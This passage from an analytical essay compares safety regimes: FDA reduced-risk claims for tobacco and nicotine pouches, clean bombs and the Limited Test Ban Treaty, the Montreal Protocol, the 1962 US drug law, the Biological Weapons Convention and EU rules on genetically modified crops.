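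Advocates of smokeless tobacco as a substitute for cigarettes often cite Sweden, where few men smoke and many use snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. *Switching to smokeless tobacco as a smoking cessation method* (Rodu and Phillips, 2008) used the same American survey as Tindle's 2006 study. It estimated that 359,000 men had switched to smokeless tobacco in their most recent attempt to quit smoking, and that 73% of them had succeeded, compared with 35% of men who used a nicotine patch. These men chose their own method, so the comparison has the same weakness as the studies of light cigarettes. Men who were less dependent on cigarettes may have found smokeless tobacco a more acceptable replacement.

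The FDA has accepted part of the argument. In 2019 it allowed the maker of a brand of Swedish snus to advertise that the product carries a lower risk of several diseases than cigarettes. The next year it let Philip Morris say that switching completely to IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to let the company say that IQOS reduces the risk of disease. In the 1960s health authorities treated a lower tar reading as good evidence of both lower exposure and lower disease risk, so the distinction would have been valuable then.

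E-cigarettes have mostly faced a separate requirement that companies get FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product. The agency again considers both users and non-users. It authorized its first e-cigarette in 2021, but it has rejected applications for more than a million flavoured products, largely because of their appeal to teenagers. Shops have still sold many e-cigarettes that FDA never authorized.

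Nicotine pouches have done better. In June 2026, the FDA allowed 20 ZYN products to carry the claim that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six conditions, including lung cancer and heart disease (FDA, 2026). The agency found that the claim was accurate, that consumers understood it, and that it would benefit the population. HCPLive (2026) reports that the FDA also noted low current use of pouches among young people, and studies in which seeing the claim did not make young adults more likely to say they would use ZYN.

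ZYN nicotine pouches are too new for anyone to have measured disease among users over decades. ConsultantLive's *FDA Grants ZYN Nicotine Pouches Modified Risk Status Compared to Cigarettes* explains that the agency relied on data from snus, which people use in a similar way and which delivers similar amounts of nicotine. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from long-term users of a comparable product, whereas the case for light cigarettes began with machine measurements of smoke. The bigger uncertainty is who will use the pouches. Smokers who add them to cigarettes rather than switching may gain little, and teenage use, now low, could rise.

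FDA's approval expires after five years, and the company must study how people use and understand the products in the meantime. The agency can withdraw it earlier if, for example, many more young people start using them. It is hard to predict whether the agency would do so. NOTUS's *FDA Lowers Risk Profile for RFK Jr.’s Preferred Nicotine Pouches* describes friction inside FDA over loosening restrictions on pouches and e-cigarettes, and notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has called pouches "probably the safest way" to consume nicotine.

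In August, FDA (2026) also authorized the sale of 11 stronger pouches under the name ZYN ULTRA. These contain 9 or 11 milligrams of nicotine, compared with 3 or 6 in the products approved in June. The reduced-risk claim applies only to the original 20, but customers who see it on one can of ZYN may well assume it covers all ZYN pouches.

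## Removing the fallout but not the weapons: "clean" bombs and underground tests

In July 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it was learning to make hydrogen bombs with less fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion. The AEC tested weapons as well as licensing reactors, and fallout had turned much of the world against its tests. The work on "clean" bombs achieved little. Moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout and let the superpowers keep testing for almost thirty years.

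### Where fallout comes from

Nuclear weapons release energy by fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium, and often also by fusion, which joins light ones such as hydrogen. Fission leaves behind fragments, many of them highly radioactive, including strontium-90, which gets into milk and then into children's bones, and iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Fusion leaves no such fragments, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to start it, and in many large bombs of the 1950s fission also supplied much of the rest of the energy. A "clean" bomb got a much smaller share of its energy from fission.

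Fallout also depends on the height of the explosion. A bomb that goes off near the ground throws up soil or coral, which soon drops back nearby with radioactive material attached. Time's *Measured Fall Out* explained that a high burst leaves most of the radioactive material in the stratosphere, as very fine particles that fall slowly over a wide area. People near the target get much less fallout, but the total can be just as large.

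Local fallout became notorious after the Bravo test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), nearly twice what its designers expected. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an official analysis found that such an explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member.

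### The "humanitarian" H-bomb

In the July 1956 announcement, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said that the tests then under way in the Pacific had been important from a humanitarian as well as a military point of view, and that large nuclear weapons need not create a mass hazard from fallout (*Statement by Lewis L. Strauss, Chairman, U. S. Atomic Energy Commission*, 1956). The physicist Ralph Lapp replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was part of the madness of the time for grown men to call an H-bomb humanitarian.

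The fission shares of three large bombs in that test series, which became public much later, partly support Strauss.

| Test | Date in 1956 | Total yield | Share from fission | Yield from fission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuni | 27 May | 3.5 megatons | 15% | 0.5 megatons |
| Navajo | 10 July | 4.5 megatons | 5% | 0.2 megatons |
| Tewa | 20 July | 5 megatons | 87% | 4.4 megatons |

Navajo was very clean for its size, although its fission alone released as much energy as about 15 Hiroshima bombs. American scientists had learned how to reduce fallout, but the government kept testing bombs that produced a great deal of it. The day after Strauss issued his statement, the United States exploded Tewa, which released about 19 times as much energy from fission as Navajo.

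*Release of Redwing Statements* (Strauss, 1956), a note Strauss wrote for his files, explains the timing of the statement. The American general James Gavin had told Congress that a large bombing campaign against Russia would kill several hundred million people in neutral or friendly countries. Officials thought the effect on opinion in Japan and the Philippines had been almost disastrous. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles crossed the room before a meeting to ask Strauss to release the statement that day. The White House then held it back for a few days because the government had just run a civil defence exercise.

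### Teller and Lawrence visit Eisenhower

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a suspension of nuclear tests. On 24 June the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who both wanted testing to continue, told President Eisenhower at the White House that further tests could produce completely clean bombs. Two days later the president predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. Dulles remained sceptical and wrote to Eisenhower, urging him not to change his position on a test ban.

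Opponents of nuclear testing wanted to end the tests because they spread radioactivity. The promise of a clean bomb let Teller and Lawrence use fallout as an argument for continuing, since they could now say that stopping would leave the world with the dirtiest weapons.

The following week, Eisenhower said in *The President's News Conference* (1957) that American bombs were already "96 percent clean", meaning that they produced 4% of the fallout of "the original bomb". This percentage didn't account for the size of the weapon. If 4% of a 10-megaton bomb's energy came from fission, the fission alone would equal 400,000 tons of TNT, or about 27 Hiroshima bombs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the whole discussion stupid. According to a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) for Eisenhower, he thought that no weapon that did a dirty job could be clean.

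Eisenhower also told reporters that once the scientists had proved the technology, they would want the Soviet Union to have it. But Teller had taken an aide aside after the White House meeting and asked him to tell the president that sharing it would be a bad idea.

The armed forces had their own reasons to be unenthusiastic about clean bombs. They wanted lighter weapons, and Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The clean bombs planned for tests in 1958 weighed six tons or more, far too much for the missiles then under development. Meanwhile, Livermore was working on a light missile warhead whose design sharply increased the fallout.

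The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced in May that reduced-fallout weapons would enter the stockpile. Nine months later, according to a White House memorandum, the stockpile contained none.

### The demonstration and Bethe's objection

Eisenhower had invited other countries to measure the fallout for themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957) describes why this was hard to arrange. To convince scientists chosen by the United Nations, the AEC would have to let them determine how much of the explosion came from fission, but that information could help another country work out how American bombs were built. The Los Alamos laboratory feared that an untested clean device might fail and produce a lot of fission in front of the visitors. Livermore doubted that anyone could prepare a convincing demonstration in time. Los Alamos also noted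 that a comparison with an ordinary bomb would be useful, but the AEC "may not wish to admit that we are testing anything but clean bombs".

In March 1958, Eisenhower announced that observers would watch a large explosion in the Pacific that summer (*The President's News Conference*, 1958), but the demonstration never took place.

The same year, Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised the White House on a possible test ban, questioned whether a completely clean bomb was worth pursuing. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, he pointed out that the military wanted clean weapons mostly for ground-level explosions against fortified targets. Even a bomb with no fission at all would release neutrons that would make the soil radioactive. He estimated this radioactivity at 1% or more of what a pure fission bomb of the same yield would produce. For a 10-megaton bomb, that is at least as much as a fission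 explosion of 100,000 tons, or nearly seven Hiroshima bombs.

Bethe's argument allowed for bombs much cleaner than most existing ones, but it undermined the case for years of extra testing to get from nearly clean to perfectly clean, the promise that had impressed Eisenhower. Bethe added that Livermore's own expert doubted anyone could build a completely clean weapon. The only use Bethe could imagine for one was in peaceful explosions, and he did not think this possibility justified more tests.

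### A public relations campaign, or preparation for limited war?

There is good evidence that the clean bomb was propaganda. Strauss rushed out his statement to calm allies, and in *Memorandum to the President* (1958), Frederick Dearborn, a presidential assistant, urged Eisenhower to use clean weapons to "regain the initiative" from the Soviet Union. Dearborn suggested a public pledge to make and use only clean weapons, but only once further testing had made this possible, so anyone who wanted the United States to keep its pledge would have to let it keep testing. He also proposed sharing the principles of clean weapons with the Soviet Union. He thought the offer was worth making for its psychological value, even though the United States didn't yet know how to build a wholly clean weapon.

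However, the paper attached to Dearborn's memorandum, by Captain John Morse of the AEC staff, shows that some officials took clean weapons seriously as a way to fight. American strategy in the mid-1950s relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which became less believable as the Soviet Union acquired the means to retaliate in turn. Morse wanted nuclear weapons that the United States could use in a small war without starting an all-out one. He argued that the more they resembled conventional weapons in characteristics and reputation, the better they could replace conventional forces, which he thought the country could not afford.

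Morse considered the objection that cleaner weapons would make war more likely. He rejected it for all-out war, because both sides would be destroyed anyway. He agreed that limited war would become more likely, but counted this as an advantage, since clean weapons would free the United States "from many of the restraints which now inhibit nuclear response".

Supporters of a safety measure have rarely written so plainly that they expect it to increase the dangerous activity. A clean bomb still kills people with blast and fire. As with the levees, halving the deaths from each explosion would therefore save no lives if leaders became twice as likely to use the bomb.

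Morse's paper is weaker evidence about what the military did. He complained that the armed forces showed little interest in clean weapons, and the absence of such weapons from the stockpile supports his complaint. An assessment of a test halt in the records of the Office of the Historian listed small clean weapons among those the country would not yet know how to build, but it gave at least as much attention to lightweight missile warheads. The idea of a clean bomb seems to have affected arguments about strategy more than it affected the arsenal.

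The promise of "clean" bombs also failed to prevent a halt in testing. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries tested hurriedly until the autumn and then stopped. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

### The treaty and the generals' price

During the moratorium, the three governments tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere fairly easily, but small underground ones resembled earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. At first they asked for about 20 inspections a year, while Khrushchev would usually accept no more than three. By 1963 President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Americans were worried partly because the Air Force had greatly overestimated, in late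 1958, how many Soviet earthquakes could be confused with tests, and secrecy kept the error hidden for several years.

A ban that exempted underground tests avoided the problem. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, had proposed one in January 1959. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, warned that any permitted testing would leave a loophole for countries trying to build their first bomb. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, then accepted it within weeks.

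The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris left the country that set them off. France and China refused to sign.

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have defeated it. That April, the chiefs had argued that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments". They agreed to support the treaty in return for four safeguards: a vigorous underground test programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better means of detecting other countries' explosions. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

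The safeguards are unusually direct evidence that a restriction legitimized the activity it still allowed. The president promised the generals many more underground tests in exchange for ending atmospheric ones. Yet Teller, who had sought an exemption for underground testing in 1958, opposed the treaty in 1963. People who wanted unlimited testing evidently saw the treaty as a real loss.

### Did testing increase?

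Whether testing increased after the treaty, as critics often say, depends on which years they compare. The averages below come from the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) and leave out 1963 because the treaty took effect that October.

| Period | All countries, tests per year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–62 | 45 | 25 | 18 |
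| 1951–62, without 1959 and 1960 | 54 | 29 | 22 |
| 1951–62, without 1962 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| 1951–62, without 1959, 1960 and 1962 | 40 | 22 | 16 |
| 1957, 1958, 1961 and 1962 only | 105 | 54 | 47 |
| 1964–72 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
| 1964–92 | 49 | 24 | 17 |

The claim that testing increased after the treaty looks strongest when the earlier average includes the two years in which the superpowers did no testing but leaves out 1962, when the world set off a record 178 explosions. By that measure, testing nearly doubled, from 33 explosions a year to 64. The claim looks weakest against the four busiest years before the treaty, which averaged 105. Neither comparison is fair. Countries crowded tests into the months before and after the agreed moratorium, so counting those busy periods without the quiet years between them exaggerates the earlier pace.

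The full 12 years are a better baseline because they include both the pause in testing and the rush around it. Against that baseline, the average number of tests a year rose by 42% in the nine years after the treaty. The United States accounts for most of this, with an increase of about two-thirds, while the Soviet average fell from 18 to 17. France and China, which the treaty didn't bind, added most of the rest. From 1964 to 1992, the world average was slightly higher than in the baseline years, and the American average was slightly lower.

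The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that American testing rose for about a decade and nearly all testing moved underground. Even this doesn't prove that the treaty caused the rise, because the United States had already carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any later year. The safeguards maintained a large programme that already existed.

If the alternative to the treaty was a comprehensive ban, the treaty enabled every later test by its signatories. A comprehensive ban was plausible, since the two sides' proposals differed by only a few inspections a year, but they had not agreed on how inspections would work, and conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could evade. If the alternative was to continue testing as in 1961 and 1962, the treaty probably held testing back, because digging a shaft or tunnel for every explosion cost more. The second alternative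 seems more likely in 1963. A comprehensive ban might have had a better chance a few years later, after tensions had eased and the seismic error had been corrected, if voters had still feared fallout.

### Leaks from underground

Gas and dust from underground tests sometimes escaped through cracks or up the shaft, which testers call venting. In December 1970 the Baneberry test in Nevada split the ground and sent a radioactive cloud about three kilometres into the air. The AEC stopped testing for six months while it reviewed its methods.

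Some vented material crossed borders, which the treaty forbade. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a State Department document that mentions a "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicize such incidents. The US government was particularly anxious to avoid public criticism of testing. Each government was best placed to detect the other's violations but had a reason to keep quiet about them.

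The archive also found that the Pentagon had monitored French atmospheric tests in the Pacific to learn about weapons effects. State Department officials worried in 1972 that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, let the monitoring continue.

### What the treaty changed

Despite the leaks, the treaty greatly reduced fallout. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 528 atmospheric tests. After 1963, France and China carried out 69 of them, the last in 1980, and the treaty's original signatories carried out none. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government finding that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. If burying a test removed even 95% of its fallout, countries would have had to test 20 times as often to cancel the benefit, but the largest plausible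 increase was about twofold.

This calculation covers only the harm done by the tests. The weapons they were meant to improve remained dangerous. According to Burr and Montford, the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), judges more mildly that it did little to limit the arms race. His view is easier to defend, because the superpowers were already improving their weapons rapidly before 1963. The treaty removed a political obstacle to doing so but gave them no new motive.

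That obstacle was the protest movement, which shrank quickly after the treaty took effect. Parents who had worried about strontium in their children's milk had got what they most wanted, and a blast under the Nevada desert was hard to see or fear. The debate was now about where to test, and few people outside government cared about that. Activists were also turning to civil rights and the Vietnam War, so the movement might well have declined anyway. But fallout had given ordinary families a personal stake in ending tests, and nothing comparable did so again for years.

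The treaty may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but only eight countries are known to have tested a weapon so far. Rhodes gives the treaty some credit, because underground tests were more expensive, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies probably mattered more. Macmillan was right to worry about a loophole. India had signed the 1963 treaty, and its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, complied with it because the test was underground. Pakistan and North Korea later tested only underground too.

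### The long road to a comprehensive ban

The United States conducted 683 tests after 1963, about two-thirds of its total. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground explosions, but not their number. The Soviet Union paused testing from 1985 to 1987 but did not persuade the United States to join it. Its last test was in October 1990. As the Cold War ended, Congress voted to halt American testing temporarily. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992, and successive presidents extended the moratorium.

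Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and countries started signing it in September 1996. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. By then, 33 years after the 1963 treaty, the main nuclear powers had finished designing most of the weapons they wanted. Defenders of the 1963 treaty can still call it a first step towards the full ban, since the two sides learned that they could reach an agreement and keep it.

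Better instruments have largely overcome the technical objection that kept underground tests out of the earlier treaty. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors could detect explosions above 1,000 tons of TNT with high probability. The political objections have lasted longer. The comprehensive treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and in October 2025 nine of them had not. The nine included the United States and China, which had signed the treaty; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not; and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

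Most countries have observed the ban anyway. By October 2025, only North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. At the end of that month, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

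## Safety regimes that held a hazard back

Recombinant DNA research, high-containment laboratories and American underground nuclear testing all grew under safety rules. Cases like these can't by themselves show why the growth happened, because rules that shrank other hazards may have had the same features. This section compares them with four regimes that have a reputation for holding something back, which cover chemicals that damage the ozone layer, new medicines in the United States, biological weapons, and genetically modified crops in Europe.

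Safety regimes credited with holding a hazard back do not always deserve the credit. An activity can also stay small because few people want it, a substitute is cheap, or the public is hostile to it. The worst violator of the biological weapons ban was expanding its programme when it signed.

### A falling cap on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs.

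The Montreal Protocol limits each country's total consumption of ozone-depleting substances, whereas a reactor licence or a tar rating applies to one unit at a time. The current treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical counted in proportion to the ozone it destroys. A ton of CFC-113 does about 80% as much damage as a ton of CFC-11, so a country at its limit could replace four tons of CFC-11 with five tons of CFC-113, but could not increase the total damage.

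The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze CFC production and consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut both to 25% of that level from 1994, and stop in 1996 except for uses that the members agreed were essential. The version signed in 1987 had required only a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. Governments could tighten it quickly because a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the other members can lower the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them.

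Developing countries could wait ten years, as long as they used no more than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. This allowance was generous, since a country of a billion people could have used 300,000 tons a year. Richer members also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Just over half of this is new money.

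The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them, unless the non-member could show that it was already keeping to the limits. A country therefore could not stay out and sell CFCs to members, and a non-member without its own CFC factories would lose its suppliers in member countries. Every country eventually joined.

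The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere has recovered much more slowly because CFCs last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full text of the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

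### Did substitutes do the work?

The expectation of limits on CFCs helped to produce the substitutes that made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had largely dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced. The limits also gave the substitutes a market, because some early substitutes cost considerably more than CFCs and buyers had little reason to switch unless they had to. This is a strong case of rules, and not just available substitutes, holding a hazard back, although the rules might have failed if substitutes had been harder to develop.

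The treaty restricted CFCs without restricting refrigeration. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. The limits on CFCs thus enabled a climate hazard. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to limit HFCs too, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that the Kigali limits will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

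The definition of production has also left a gap because it excludes feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Some feedstock leaks. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Scientists can detect such problems because they measure the air independently of government reports. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen despite the ban, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. They have also found a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas. At their November 2026 meeting, the members responded to that gap only by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

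### Proof that a medicine works

In 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required American companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the evidence was so thin, despite intense pressure from the company. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies, and thousands of cases were eventually found around the world. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the FDA's knowledge.

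Congress tightened drug law in October 1962. A company now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. Before testing a drug on people, the company had to send the FDA its animal test results and trial plans.

The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted 233 new active ingredients introduced in the United States between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The number of companies introducing at least one new ingredient fell from 51 to 23. According to Econlib, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that effective new drugs dropped from 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after.

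Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from growth in the demand for medicine and attributed the entire shortfall to the 1962 law. But companies might also have run out of easy discoveries after the productive 1950s. Thalidomide had given doctors and manufacturers reason to be wary of new drugs whatever the law required, and advances in toxicology were making tests more elaborate and expensive. The FDA suggested that most of the drugs that disappeared were unimportant, but new drugs' share of total sales also fell, from 20% to 5.5%.

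### The comparison with Britain

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a comparison to separate these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had harmed many British children. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, at 1963 prices.

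| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the research cost of a new drug rose about 5.9-fold in the United States and 2.8-fold in Britain. If American costs had risen only as much as British ones, a new drug in the United States would have cost a little under half as much to research. In a fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues similarly found that regulation multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

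They had only two years of British data from before 1962 as a baseline. But they chose assumptions that would tend to understate the effect of American regulation. For example, they treated the whole British decline before 1971 as unrelated to rules. The last row of the table also fits their conclusion, since British productivity fell by more than half around the time Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

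The 1962 law therefore constrained new drugs, though perhaps only half as much as Peltzman claimed. It also moved some first launches abroad. Two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of those that reached Britain in 1972–74, nearly two-thirds went on sale in the United States later or had not gone on sale there at all.

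### The cost of delay

Patients can die waiting for a good drug. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the 1962 law caused a worse tragedy than thalidomide, "six decades of lost lives", and would have done little or nothing to prevent the original disaster. The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who think the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide even under the new rules, because laboratories rarely used the rodent strain that would have revealed the defects, and a typical trial was too small to detect them in babies.

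That argument leaves out how thalidomide reached Americans. Kelsey kept it off the market under the old law, but the company could still hand it out widely as an experimental drug. The new controls on human testing addressed this practice. They did not depend on the requirement to prove effectiveness, which slowed drugs down the most, so critics can accept the controls and still object to that requirement.

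A stronger criticism is that the FDA applies much the same standard of proof to every disease. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 version of this argument, notes that trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. It cites an analysis that puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 24–28%, because patients who will soon die lose far more by missing a drug that helps than by trying one that fails.

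FDA reviewers concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. Peltzman put the share below 10%, based on the opinions of hospitals and medical panels. The two figures are hard to compare because the FDA reviewed thousands of products, including new versions of old drugs, while Peltzman looked at new active ingredients. If the FDA's figure is closer, many patients before 1962 were paying for drugs that did not work, and some were taking them in place of something better.

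The law may also have helped the industry in the long run. The FDA credits it with increasing public confidence in medicines and pushing many companies to set up rigorous research programmes for the first time. The agency is likely to view its own powers favourably, but the claim is plausible because doctors have more reason to prescribe an unfamiliar drug if somebody has checked that it works. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, which reduced the delays. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the products had used a special designation or an expedited route, and that such changes had contributed to a rise in approvals.

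### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows no quantity of these weapons, offers no licences for them and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any investigation of itself. Only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to pursue a debunked story about biological weapons in Ukraine.

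The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once, and at about the same time began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind ever, and says it continued under Russia into at least the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. Chas (2022) notes that the full extent of the programme emerged only after insiders defected.

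An earlier warning came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany reported on the outbreak that October, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* (2017). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. No other government had a right to inspect the plant, so none could establish the cause. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

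In May 1990, Britain and the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and officials at Biopreparat helped write the denial. Ken Alibek, who delivered it to the foreign ministry and later defected, described the denial in his memoir as a lie from beginning to end.

Most countries have never built biological weapons, but that is probably due mostly to weak demand rather than to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had a large programme from 1943, and President Nixon ended it in 1969, three years before the treaty. Germs are awkward weapons for an army because they act slowly and the wind can carry them back, and a country with nuclear weapons has little need for another way to kill on that scale. The convention may still have helped by making such weapons shameful, so that even governments that wanted them had to hide the work.

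It could also have made cheating more attractive, because a country that keeps a weapon gains an advantage when others give it up and relax their defences. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders reasoned this way, since many apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Countries that obeyed the ban on biological weapons gave up very little, because it allows research on vaccines and other defences. That exception also makes inspection difficult. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the work produces no signal comparable to the tremor of an underground nuclear test or CFCs in the air. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement after more than six years of negotiation, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching determined cheats. The Soviet record suggests that it was reasonable to doubt inspectors would catch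 such cheats, but having no inspectors had already failed.

### Modified crops in Europe

American farmers plant about 70 million hectares of genetically modified crops, mainly maize, soybeans and cotton. In 2019, farmers in the European Union planted little more than 100,000 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain. The EU's smaller area of arable land explains very little of this gap of more than 600 to one.

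Under EU legislation adopted in 2001, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop must submit it for a risk assessment, obtain authorization and label the product. Approval to grow a crop is separate from approval to import it. European governments have approved dozens of modified crops for import, and European livestock eat large amounts of modified soy. But for many years European farmers have been able to grow only one type, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998.

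The scientific risk assessments don't explain why approvals stopped there. In 2001, a company applied to sell seed for another insect-resistant maize, and the EU's food safety agency repeatedly found it no more dangerous than ordinary maize. When ministers considered it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, and European farmers never grew it. Since 2015, governments have also been able to opt out of letting farmers grow crops that the EU has approved, and more than half did so within months.

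Public hostility was behind many of those votes, and it also discouraged companies directly. European supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s, and in 2012 the chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Even with looser rules, farmers might have struggled to sell modified crops as food.

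But many farmers wanted the crops for animal feed, and meat and milk from animals fed on them need no label. In parts of Spain where a boring caterpillar damages maize, farmers widely adopted the resistant variety. The effect of the rules was even clearer in Romania, where farmers grew more than 100,000 hectares of modified soybeans in 2006. Demand had not suddenly disappeared the following January, but they had to stop when the country joined the EU, which had not approved that crop for planting. Across Europe, hostile voters and strict rules together held the crops back, much as opponents of American reactors needed hearings and courts to turn their objections into delay.

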